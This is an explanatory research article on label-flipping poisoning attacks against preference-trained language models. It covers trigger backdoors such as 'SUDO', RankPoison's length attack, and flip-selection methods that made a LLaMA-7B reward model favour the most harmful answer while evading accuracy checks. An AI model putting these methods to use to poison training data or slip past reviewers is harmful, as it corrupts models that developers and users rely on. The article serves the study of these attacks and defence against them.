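# Flipped Preference Labels: Poisoning Attacks on Preference-Trained Language Models

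## How preference labels train a model and what flipping them can change

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. Its developers then train it further to make its answers useful and acceptable. Part of this later training uses preference labels. To create a label, a person or a program compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. A *label flip* reverses that mark without changing the prompt or either answer. Someone who can flip enough labels, or the right ones, can change how the trained model behaves without writing any of the text it learns from. Researchers call such tampering with training data *poisoning*.

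Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the later training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Preference training dominated the field in early 2023. It is now one stage among several but remains common. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a preference stage between the other two in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes the same kind of stage and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that had one.

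### From a comparison to a score

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two candidate answers and a label for the better one. The label holds a single bit. It does not record how much better the preferred answer is, or why. To get from many such bits to a quantity that training can use, developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap d = r(A) − r(B):

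P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of zero means an even chance that a judge prefers A. A gap of 2.20 means that nine judges in ten prefer A, and a gap of −2.20 means that one in ten does.

A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. Developers often build it from the language model itself, with an extra layer on top that puts out one number for a prompt and an answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain. Training then makes the recorded labels as probable as it can, by minimising the average over all pairs of

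loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The label only determines which of the two scores in this formula has the minus sign. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) represents the label as a number w that is either +1 or −1, so the loss becomes −log σ(w·d). Flipping the label changes w to −w.

If the reward model scores the better answer higher by d, the loss is −log σ(d) with the honest label and −log σ(−d) with the flipped one, so flipping the label raises the loss by exactly d. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to choose which labels to flip. It keeps the pairs with the smallest differences, because flipping them should disturb the rest of the training least.

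Training moves by small steps, so how strongly each label pushes on the gap matters too. An honest label pushes the gap d up with a force of 1 − σ(d), and a flipped one pushes it down with a force of σ(d). Where the reward model already gives the better answer a 90% chance, these forces are 0.1 and 0.9, so at that point one flipped label balances nine honest ones. This loss therefore gives a wrong label more weight when the pair is clear-cut. Flipping a label changes its push by 1 whatever the gap, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds a theory of flip attacks on a version of this fact.

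### Rankings that become pairs

Annotators sometimes rank more than two answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes labellers who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of k answers gives k(k−1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair, so four answers give six and nine give 36. Reversing a ranking of four answers flips all six labels. Swapping two adjacent answers flips one label, and moving the last of four answers to the top flips three.

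The InstructGPT team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted because each of a prompt's k answers appeared in k−1 pairs. They then trained on all the pairs from a prompt together and divided the loss by the number of pairs. This averaging affects how poisoned labels should be counted, because it gives a reversed ranking of nine answers the same weight as a reversed ranking of four. If the pairs were separate items, the ranking of nine would have six times the weight of the ranking of four.

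Rankings also limit which combinations of labels an attacker can submit. Someone who ranks A above B, B above C and C above D cannot also rank D above A. Formal accounts of label flipping usually assume the attacker can choose any set of labels, which fits data collected two answers at a time better than rankings.

### From scores to a language model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model is only the halfway point. The language model now writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores. In this setting researchers call the language model a *policy*, a rule that gives each answer a probability for each prompt. Training maximises

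average of r(answer) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the *reference policy*, the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

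This objective contains no labels, so a flipped label can affect the language model only through the scores. The attacker also has no control over the answers the model writes in this phase. Rando and Tramèr (2023) therefore expected, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, that RLHF would be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning.

The penalty also governs how strongly a change in the scores shows up in the answers. The policy that maximises the objective is

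π(answer) = π₀(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. The odds of A against B are then the reference odds multiplied by e^(d/β). With β = 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies them by nine. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, use β = 0.1 in most of their experiments. At that value the same gap multiplies the odds by nine to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion, while a gap of −0.41 divides them by about 58. So at low β even a mild reversal of the scores amounts to a drastic reversal in the ideal policy. Real training runs need not get that far.

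*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it gives the score in terms of the policy: r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Both answers in a pair share the same Z, which cancels when one subtracts their scores. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

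This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β log(π/π₀). Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy's ordering of the pair is more wrong. A flip swaps the roles of the two answers, and the attacker's label now acts directly on the language model.

### What an attacker can change

In a *label-only attack*, the attacker can only flip labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, define this as choosing at most K of N pairs and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in each. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, justify such a limit on the grounds that an attacker can run only so many fake accounts, reach only so many users' devices with malware, or bribe only so many annotators.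 The prompts and answers normally exist before any annotator sees them and are harder to alter. Kusaka and colleagues call the case of an annotator who can change only the label "arguably the most realistic scenario".

A *trigger attack* ties the bad behaviour to a cue in the prompt. In Rando and Tramèr's version, a malicious annotator writes a prompt that asks for something harmful, ends it with a secret word such as "SUDO", and labels the more harmful answer as the better one. After training, anyone who knows the word can add it to a request to trigger the behaviour. The annotator must control prompts as well as labels. Wang and colleagues object that annotators can usually change only the rankings, and that a strange word makes the poisoned records easy to find. They instead use questions that begin with "How" as the trigger, which were already in the data. Their attack only requires flipping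 labels, so it is both a trigger attack and a label-only attack.

An *injection attack* adds new pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write answers that mention a target such as Coca Cola or Pfizer favourably or unfavourably, then adds pairs in which those answers are labelled as preferred. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) also uses a language model, but to insert a name such as Tesla into the preferred answer in existing pairs, and it appends a trigger to the prompt. Another attack in *PoisonBench* swaps the two existing answers in a pair and appends the trigger "What do you think?".

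An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the answers already in the data. If none of them praises Coca-Cola, no choice of flips can make such an answer win a comparison. Where suitable answers exist, though, one flip shifts the vote margin as much as two injected pairs, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

### What an attacker may aim at

Wu and colleagues study attackers who want to make a reward model score particular answers higher or lower. For example, an attacker might try to lower the scores of answers containing vaccine information to keep it out of a chatbot's replies. They count an attack as successful to the extent that the target scores above or below other answers, depending on the attacker's goal. In the most extreme case, flipping 0.3% of the labels achieved complete success.

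Other attackers may want to shift a trait of all the model's answers. Wang and colleagues chose length because commercial services charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), so longer answers cost users more. Length also has little to do with safety, and they wanted to know whether an attacker could change such a trait while the model stayed harmless.

Rando and Tramèr aim to undo safety training, as do Pathmanathan and colleagues, who reverse labels that had marked the less harmful answer as preferred. In the theoretical papers, the attacker has a complete target policy in mind, which can represent any of these aims, and the problem is to find the smallest number of flips that leads training to it.

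### A worked example of the cost

The usual measure of an attack's size is the *poisoning rate*, the share of all preference pairs that the attacker changes. In the 42,537 pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues use, a rate of 0.5% is about 212 pairs. The rate alone is a poor guide to how hard the attacker's aim is to reach.

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 comparisons. Ten of them are between answer A and answer B, and nine of those favour A. Neither answer appears in any other comparison. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted chance that A is preferred equals the share of labels favouring A, so σ(d) = 0.9 and the gap d is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If an attacker flips five of the nine labels that favour A, which is 0.05% of the dataset, four labels favour A and six favour B. The gap becomes ln(4/6) ≈ −0.41, so B now scores higher than A.

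Now suppose that each of the 10,000 comparisons pairs a polite answer with a rude one, and that 7,000 favour the polite answer. After 2,000 flips, each side has 5,000. An attacker therefore needs at least 2,001 flips to make rudeness score higher. That is a poisoning rate just above 20%, or 400 times the rate that was enough for A and B.

If n comparisons bear on a question and a share p of them favours one side, reversing the outcome takes just over n(p − ½) flips. An attacker who injects new pairs instead would need about twice as many. For example, if A leads B nine to one, the attacker would have to add at least nine pairs that favour B to put B ahead.

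Whether a few flipped labels change a result depends on the margin as well as the number of labels. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between the answers of two language models, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model. Many votes helped determine the order of the top two models, but their scores were nearly tied. Flipping the two votes would have helped GPT-4-0125-preview even more than removing them.

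A secret trigger also changes how many flipped labels an attack needs. If the word "SUDO" occurs only in the attacker's own pairs, no honest label directly shows what the model should do when it sees the word, so there is no majority to overturn. With a common cue such as "How", the flips have to outweigh the honest labels already attached to it. Even with a secret trigger, the network needs enough examples to learn that the word marks an exception to everything else in the data.

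A real reward model does not keep a separate score for each answer, as this example assumes. Answers that resemble A share much of its internal representation in the network, so labels on them also raise or lower A's score. An attacker may therefore face more opposing labels than the ten direct comparisons suggest, but may also find more labels that would help if flipped.

### Stealth and the lack of an answer key

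An attack that visibly damaged the model would not last long, so Wu and colleagues measure *stealth*. An attack is stealthy if it hardly lowers ordinary test accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred.

In the worked example, the attack that needs fewer flipped labels is also harder to detect. If the test set has the same mix of pairs as the training data, A and B account for one test pair in a thousand. Reversing their order lowers accuracy on those pairs from 90% to 10%, but lowers accuracy on the whole test set by only 0.08 percentage points. When a reward model has learned to prefer rudeness, its accuracy drops from 70% to 30%.

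Accuracy on ordinary test pairs can fail to reveal poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset of helpfulness comparisons with and without their injected pairs, and average accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 71.8% in both cases. But with the injected pairs, the reward models scored the attacker's kind of answer higher than the one people had preferred in 87.8% of comparisons, up from 22.2%. Rando and Tramèr likewise found that reward models kept their accuracy on clean test data even with 10% of the training pairs poisoned. For attacks that use triggers, Fu and colleagues define a stealth score, which is higher the more closely the poisoned model matches a clean one on prompts without the trigger.

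Wu and colleagues go further and argue that even a fall of more than ten percent need not arouse suspicion, because people disagree about preferences. This seems to overstate how easily an attack would escape notice, since a team that had trained earlier reward models on similar data would probably investigate a drop from 73% to 63%.

A preference label has no recorded correct answer to check it against, whereas anyone can check whether a photograph labelled "cat" shows a cat. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A reviewer cannot tell from an unexpected label alone whether it reflects malice, an unusual taste or random label noise (a chance error).

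Some flipped labels are easier to notice than others. A label looks wrong to almost any reviewer if it ranks instructions for a violent crime above a polite refusal, or marks gibberish as the better answer. When Fu and colleagues swap answers to weaken a trait such as honesty, they therefore prioritize pairs whose answers are close in overall quality, where the swap is harder to notice.

Some labels are assigned according to which model wrote each answer, rather than by human judgment. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a language model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Anyone who kept a record of which model wrote which answer could use it to find flipped labels in these pairs.

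## Flips aimed at one answer in a reward model

An attacker who wants one answer to win but can flip only a limited number of labels has to work out which flips would help most. Wu and colleagues developed two families of methods for this in a 2024 preprint that later appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They call an attack that raises the score of a chosen target a *promotion attack*, and one that lowers it a *demotion attack*. They tested both on a language model, simulated robots, video games and product reviews, so they use the term "outcomes" where the previous section used "answers".

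### The attacker's two-level problem

The attacker's problem contains the developer's. On the inner level, the developer trains a reward model R by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on the labels it receives. On the outer level, the attacker flips at most B labels so that this training produces a reward model that favours the target c:

choose at most B flips to maximise F = P(R(c) ≥ R(x)), where R minimises the loss on the flipped data

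Here x is an outcome drawn at random from those the target will compete with. With several targets, the attacker adds up their probabilities. A demotion attack minimises F instead of maximising it. The attacker does not know the true distribution of competing outcomes, so they sample some, for instance from the dataset, and count how many the target matches or beats.

The paper reports that share as the success rate. For a single target, it is a rank among the sampled outcomes, not the fraction of attempted attacks that worked. A success rate of 60% means the target scores at least as high as 60% of the sampled outcomes, and 100% means none of them outscores it.

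This measure needs some care with language models because its definition does not require the sampled outcomes to answer the same prompt as the target. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor, as Kusaka and colleagues point out, the best policy. A target's score could therefore rise above those of answers to other prompts without rising relative to other answers to its own prompt.

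Trying every set of flips is infeasible because there are more than 10^264 ways to choose 90 pairs out of 30,000, and checking each one requires training a reward model.

### Gradient ascent on relaxed labels

One family of attacks treats each label as a continuous value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning indifference, so that the attacker can work out how a slight change in each label would affect the target. The success rate is no use for this because it stays flat until the target overtakes another outcome, then jumps. Wu and colleagues instead use the gap between the target's score and the average score of the sampled outcomes. This substitute is imperfect because the gap can keep growing after the target ranks first.

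The labels affect this gap only through training. When training has finished, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters θ is zero. If a label changes slightly, the parameters have to shift until the gradient is zero again. The implicit function theorem gives the size of that shift:

dθ/dδ = −H⁻¹ · d(∇L)/dδ

where δ is the change in the labels, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is the *Hessian*, a table with one entry for every pair of parameters that describes how the loss curves. For the Bradley–Terry loss, moving one pair's label towards its losing answer changes the gap at the rate

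[∇R(c) − average ∇R(x)]ᵀ · H⁻¹ · [∇R(loser) − ∇R(winner)]

Each ∇R gives how much the score of one outcome changes with each parameter. So a pair is worth flipping if the parameter changes that raise the score of its losing answer relative to its winning answer also raise the target's score relative to the average.

The attacker computes this rate for every pair, moves the labels accordingly, and flips the B labels that moved furthest. Neural networks start training from random parameters that the attacker does not know, so Wu and colleagues run the calculation on several randomly initialised networks and average the results. The averaging mattered in the robot tasks, where an alternative that pre-trains a network before computing the gradients had a success rate close to zero. Knowing the network's architecture mattered much less, because attacks computed on a different network worked about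 as well.

The Hessian is what keeps this method from scaling to language models. The networks in the robot tasks have three layers with a middle layer of 32 units. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, and the attack needs its inverse. Wu and colleagues tried three ways around this on their mid-sized tasks:

- They approximated the inverse with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids writing the Hessian out. A single attack took about 12 hours on the video games and about 5 hours on the product reviews.
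- They trained a reward model on clean data and used its internal representation of each outcome as a shorter input. This ignores the fact that poisoned training would change the representation.
- They compressed each input to 20 numbers with principal component analysis and attacked a small stand-in network. On the video games this worked best of the three.

They ran no gradient attack on the language model because they considered the network too large. Compressing its representations to 20 numbers might have made one feasible, so the language model results may not be the best an attacker could do.

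### Flipping the pairs nearest the target

The other family of attacks is much simpler. The attacker measures how far the losing answer in each pair is from the target and flips the B pairs with the smallest distances. An honest label on such a pair lowers the reward for an answer that resembles the target, which also lowers the target's reward. Flipping the label raises both. To demote a target, the attacker measures distances from the winning answers instead. If there are several targets, the attacker uses the distance to the nearest one.

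Wu and colleagues call these *rank-by-distance* attacks and try three distances: the Euclidean distance between the inputs, the difference between the scores that a clean reward model gives the two answers, and the distance between the answers' representations inside that model. The first requires no knowledge of the model. An attacker who holds the dataset could train the clean reward model that the other two require.

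Nearest-answer selection simplifies the gradient formula by using only the resemblance between the losing answer and the target. The attacker just has to sort a list, but the method ignores the winning answer. If both answers in a pair resemble the target, a flip raises the reward for one and lowers it for the other, so the target's reward rises little.

### Ninety flips against a LLaMA-7B reward model

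For the language model test, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 model, on Stanford's Alpaca dataset to follow instructions. They then trained it as a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of about 30,000 comparisons between answers to mostly harmful questions. People had labelled each comparison separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the experiment used only the harmlessness labels.

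The target for promotion was the answer that the clean reward model scored lowest, meaning most harmful, and the target for demotion was the answer it scored highest. These are the hardest targets available because each has to move from one end of the ranking to the other.

Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 pairs, gave both attacks a 100% success rate. The answer that the clean model rated most harmful now scored at least as high as every outcome in the comparison sample. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed, and none of the defences that Wu and colleagues tried on this model helped much. Selecting pairs by score worked about as well as selecting them by internal representation.

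This was a single run because of the computation required, while the paper's other results average five runs on separately collected data. One run with one target in each direction shows that such an attack can work, but not how much the result would vary with another target or random start.

### Why so few flips were enough

Wu and colleagues attribute the result largely to the structure of the data. They argue that the comparisons cover a fairly small set of prompts and answers, so many outcomes are identical or nearly identical, and a target often has many near neighbours. Flipping the labels of those neighbours changes the target's score too. If this is right, a dataset with more varied prompts and answers should be harder to attack this way, because the nearest losing answers would be further from the target and each flip would change its score less. They did not test this by removing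 near-duplicates or by repeating the attack on a more varied dataset.

*BeaverTails* (2023), the paper cited for the dataset, describes a release with 30,207 answers to 7,774 prompts and 30,144 comparisons for harmlessness. About three quarters of the prompts had three different answers, a fifth had six, and the rest had more. Each comparison involves two answers, so an answer appears in about two comparisons on average. If the target is typical, exact repeats of it could account for only a few of the 90 flips, and most of the effect must come from similar answers.

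The comparable performance of the two distances also suggests that similar wording may not be essential. When the target is the lowest-scored answer in the data, an attacker who selects by score flips the pairs whose losing answers have the next-lowest scores, meaning those the clean model rates most harmful, whatever they are about. Many of these will be clear-cut pairs, where a wrong label affects training most. The flips may have taught the model that the worst answers are good ones, in which case duplicates would matter less than Wu and colleagues suppose. The two selections may also overlap heavily, since the most harmful answers in a safety dataset could well resemble one another. Published results do not separate these explanations. The difference matters for defense, because removing near-duplicates would help against an attack that depends on them but not against one that depends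 on extreme scores.

Selecting by score has a drawback for the attacker, since flips on clear-cut pairs are the easiest for a human reviewer to notice.

### From the reward model to the language model

Wu and colleagues also ran RLHF with poisoned reward models. For this test, they instead counted an attack as successful if the trained policy chose the target response to a prompt. They picked the target at random rather than using the lowest-scored answer, and the policy trained on clean labels chose it less than 1% of the time.

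| Poisoning rate | Approximate number of flips | Policy chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | under 1% |
| 1% | 300 | 93% |
| 3% | 900 | 93.5% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 99% |

This is better evidence of practical harm than the ranking result because it concerns what the language model does and doesn't depend on comparing scores across prompts. Rando and Tramèr had expected RLHF to be hard to poison, but the reinforcement learning phase gave little protection, at least for this target. The KL-penalised objective may be part of the reason, since it can make an answer with a moderate lead in score dominate the final policy.

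The lowest rate in this test was 1%, more than three times the rate in the main result. No experiment shows that 90 flips would affect the language model through the reward model. Tripling the flips from 1% to 3% added only half a percentage point, which suggests that the effect was already near its maximum at 1% and a lower rate might also have worked. This test also had only one target.

### Control and recommendation tasks

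The same attacks were less successful on some of the other tasks, even at much higher poisoning rates. Three of these tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The reward model compares two 30-step stretches of a simulated robot's movement, and the simulator's own reward determines which one is preferred. For the recommendation task, Wu and colleagues turned Amazon ratings of home and kitchen products into comparisons between pairs of reviews. The table gives the success rates of the best promotion attacks, with the number of flips calculated from the size of each training set.

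| Task and reward model | Training pairs | Poisoning rate | Flips | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, LLaMA-7B | about 30,000 | 0.3% | about 90 | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 4,500 | 1% | 45 | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 4,500 | 5% | 225 | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 4,500 | 10% | 450 | 100% |
| Hopper robot, neural network | 1,250 | 5% | about 60 | over 60% |
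| Hopper robot, neural network | 1,250 | 10% | 125 | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker2D robots, neural network | 1,250 | 10% | 125 | just over 50% |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the rates that the language model is extremely vulnerable. The contrast between the language model and the robot looks smaller when measured in number of flips. Ninety flips took the LLaMA target to the top, and 125 took the Hopper target most of the way there. The rates differ by a factor of more than 30 largely because the safety dataset is 24 times the size of the robot dataset. As with answers A and B in the worked example, the attack depends on the labels that bear on the target, and a larger dataset does not necessarily contain more of those. The rate of 0.3% is therefore a poor guide to how many flips an attacker would need against a dataset of a million pairs. If the extra pairs had nothing to do with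 the target, about 90 flips might still be enough, at a rate of 0.009%. If they included many more answers like the target, the attacker would need more flips.

Reacher and Walker2D are still hard to attack when difficulty is measured by the number of flips. A success rate just over 50% means that 125 flips raised the worst movement in the dataset to about the middle of the ranking. This is possibly because the simulator makes no errors, so every honest label agrees with the true reward and the attacker has no disagreement among labels to exploit.

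Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion in the robot tasks. For Hopper, nearest-answer selection reached almost 100% success at a poisoning rate of 1%, or about a dozen flips. Attacks on five targets at once worked about as well as attacks on one.

Attacks had lower success rates in three Atari video games, where the reward model takes images as input, than in the robot tasks. The best promotion attacks in the games came close to 50% with 5% of the labels flipped. The best attack depended on the task. Gradient attacks did best in the robot tasks when the attacker could flip many labels, gradient and nearest-answer attacks were about equal for promotion in the video games, and nearest-answer selection was clearly better on the Amazon reviews with a neural network. The ranking of distance measures also varied between games, with Euclidean distance the worst nearest-answer method in Breakout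 and the best in Qbert.

The attacker had to choose the pairs well. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Wu and colleagues tested a baseline that flipped randomly chosen labels in the robot tasks, and the reward models were quite robust to it.

These experiments mostly assume that the attacker sees the whole dataset and can flip any label, but an annotator normally sees only a small part. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who know and can change only a subset of the pairs, and found that success fell relatively slowly as the subset shrank. They ran this test on the robots and the video games but not on the language model, where finding the right 90 pairs among 30,000 may depend more on seeing all of them.

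### Linear models and neural networks

The Amazon reviews allow a rare direct comparison between a linear reward model, the kind that most theorems about label flips assume, and a neural network trained on the same data. Attacks on the neural network reached a 100% success rate at a poisoning rate of 5%, while attacks on the linear model reached it only at 10%. The network did slightly better on a conventional measure, accuracy on clean test pairs, with 92.3% against 91.5% for the linear model.

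The difference may arise because the network fitted 100% of the training pairs, while the linear model fitted 92.3%. A model that can fit every label can also fit the flipped ones, but honest labels on similar pairs limit how closely a linear model can fit a flipped label.

If this holds more widely, theorems about linear models may overstate how many flips an attacker needs against a neural network. Kusaka and colleagues reach a compatible theoretical conclusion, that training the features along with the rest of the model makes the attacker's task no harder if the attacker knows the target's features. But the experimental evidence comes from one small dataset, and both models took fixed embeddings from BERT, an older language model, as input. Fine-tuning a reward model built on LLaMA also changes the embeddings, and the LLaMA experiment had no linear model for comparison.

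### What the sampling theorem proves

Wu and colleagues also prove a theorem about their attack objective. An attacker can measure success only on a sample of outcomes, while the target will have to compete with outcomes outside that sample. The choice of flips might suit the sample and do badly elsewhere. The theorem gives a sample size that limits this risk:

N > (64/ε²) · [2(d + 1) · ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ)]

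With probability at least 1 − γ, the best success rate that any allowed set of flips can reach on N sampled outcomes is at most ε below the best possible rate on the full distribution. The proof treats the attacker as a learner choosing among all the reward models that some set of flips could produce, then applies a standard bound on how well the best choice on a sample carries over to new cases. The required sample size grows only polynomially with 1/ε and with d, the dimension of the class of reward models (for a linear model, the number of features), which justifies using a sample to guide the attack.

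The bound is very loose at the scale of the experiments. For a linear model with 20 features, an ε of 0.1 and a γ of 0.05, it requires about 1.3 million sampled outcomes, while the Amazon training set contains at most 9,000. The theorem also assumes that the class of reward models forms a vector space, so that adding two models gives another model in the class. Linear models on fixed features satisfy this, but neural networks with trained inner layers generally do not, so the result does not directly apply to the LLaMA reward model.

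The theorem also does not imply that an attack will succeed. It would hold even if the best possible set of B flips lifted the target past only 10% of its rivals, as long as the attacker saw a similar figure on the sample. It also concerns the best set of flips, which neither family of attacks is guaranteed to find. The evidence that a few flips can be enough comes entirely from the experiments.

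### Later attacks on reward models

As of late 2026, no one seems to have replicated the LLaMA-7B experiment, either on a larger model or on other preference data. Later papers study related attacks in which the attacker has different aims or powers.

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes the attack closest in method, which also poisons a reward model by flipping labels. The attacker chooses a topic instead of a single answer, finds the preference pairs about that topic and flips all or some of their labels. The resulting reward model scores answers on that topic too high or too low. The attacker doesn't need to measure distances to a target, but the number of flips depends on how much of the dataset deals with the topic.

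*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) extends preference poisoning to models that generate images from text. Its attack, BadReward, injects new preference pairs into the training data, which requires more access than flipping labels. The injected pairs have a wide quality margin and a clean meaning. The usual filters select on preference margin, text quality and diversity, and are not designed to catch such pairs.

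In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), attackers add a trigger to selected prompts and flip their labels. The attacks can target supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO in sequence, and may come from one attacker or from several who are unaware of one another. They depend on the trigger, whereas Wu and colleagues' attack affects its target without one.

Two papers use only label flips. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues aim for a complete target policy and test their methods on log-linear policies, using synthetic data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Kusaka and colleagues test models as large as Llama-2-13B, nearly twice the size of LLaMA-7B, but their attacks make answers longer rather than promote a particular one.

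The broadest evidence on model size comes from Fu and colleagues, who poisoned preference data for 22 models with attacks that add a trigger to the prompt. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and the effect of size varied by model family.

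## Flips that make a model's answers longer

Wu and colleagues needed about 90 flips to make a reward model rank one chosen answer first. Changing a trait of all of a language model's answers takes far more flips. The best-documented attack of this kind is RankPoison, which Wang and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the ACL conference in 2024. The attacker flips labels in a safety dataset to make the trained model write longer answers, while trying to leave its safety training intact.

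### How RankPoison selects pairs

The attacker starts from the whole dataset and narrows it down:

1. Keep the pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter than the rejected one. Flipping any of these makes the longer answer the winner.
2. Score both answers in each remaining pair with a reward model trained on clean labels. Keep the pairs with the smallest gaps between the two scores, up to a quarter of the whole dataset.
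3. Sort these pairs by how much longer the rejected answer is, and flip those with the largest differences until the flips make up 5% of the dataset.

Wang and colleagues chose the last two rules empirically, but a linear reward model, which scores an answer as a weighted sum of fixed features, may help explain why they work well together. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues show that flipping a pair's label in such a model shifts the training gradient by the pair's *feature difference*, the features of one answer minus those of the other, regardless of the model's current weights. If length is one of the features, flipping a pair with a large length difference causes a large shift in the gradient for the length weight. The gap between the clean scores measures how far the feature difference extends in the direction of the clean model's weights,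 so flipping a pair with a small gap does little to reverse the clean model's judgments. This explanation is only approximate for the experiment, because a reward model built on LLaMA is not linear.

### How a safety label can reward length

If the preferred answer in a pair is both safer and longer, the label does not show which property decided the choice, and training adds weight to any feature that helps predict the preferred answer. When an attacker flips a pair whose answers are about equally safe, length may be the clearest difference between them.

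Unflipped labels often favour longer answers too. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared winning and losing answers in four preference datasets and found that the winners were longer on average in all four. In votes from Chatbot Arena, winners averaged 192 words and losers 160. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length.

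The safety data in the RankPoison experiment had a mild preference for shorter answers, which the attacker had to overcome. A reward model trained on the clean labels scored the longer answer higher in only 41.5% of test pairs, perhaps because a refusal is often shorter than the harmful instructions it replaces.

### The main experiment on LLaMA-7B

Like Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca and trained a reward model on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. They used a version of the dataset with about 330,000 pairs, so a 5% poisoning rate means about 16,500 flips. They then trained the language model with PPO. The clean and poisoned runs differed only in their labels.

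For each test prompt, the trained model wrote one answer by always choosing the most probable next token. A moderation model, BeaverDam-7B, rated the answer in 14 categories of harm, and the answer counted as harmful if any rating exceeded 0.5.

| Measure | Clean labels | Random Flip | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
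| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Mean score from the clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.69 |
| Test pairs where the reward model scored the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Test pairs where the reward model scored the safer answer higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer on average. The poisoned model wrote more than the clean one, by any margin, on 73.1% of prompts.

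The name of the comparison attack, Random Flip, is misleading. Wang and colleagues drew its pairs only from those with a shorter winner, so every flip favoured length. Random label noise would also affect pairs with a longer winner, and those errors would push towards shorter answers, so the experiment does not show that chance errors make answers longer. Restricting the flips to pairs with a shorter winner added 10.4 tokens. Choosing among those pairs by score and length added another 12.1 and reduced the harm.

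The poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in only about half of the test pairs, yet the language model trained with it wrote much longer answers. One possible reason is that during PPO the reward model scores the language model's own answers, many of which are refusals, and it may reward length more strongly among those. The published examples fit this explanation. When asked how to make a bomb at home, the clean language model refused in 46 tokens. The poisoned one took 127 tokens, mostly repeating that making a bomb is illegal and warning about the consequences.

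### The safety filter and the poisoning rate

Without the filter on score gaps, mean length rose to 116.1 tokens, 82.4% of answers were longer than the clean model's, and 16.7% were harmful. With the filter, the attacker lost more than half of the added length but avoided nearly three quarters of the added harm.

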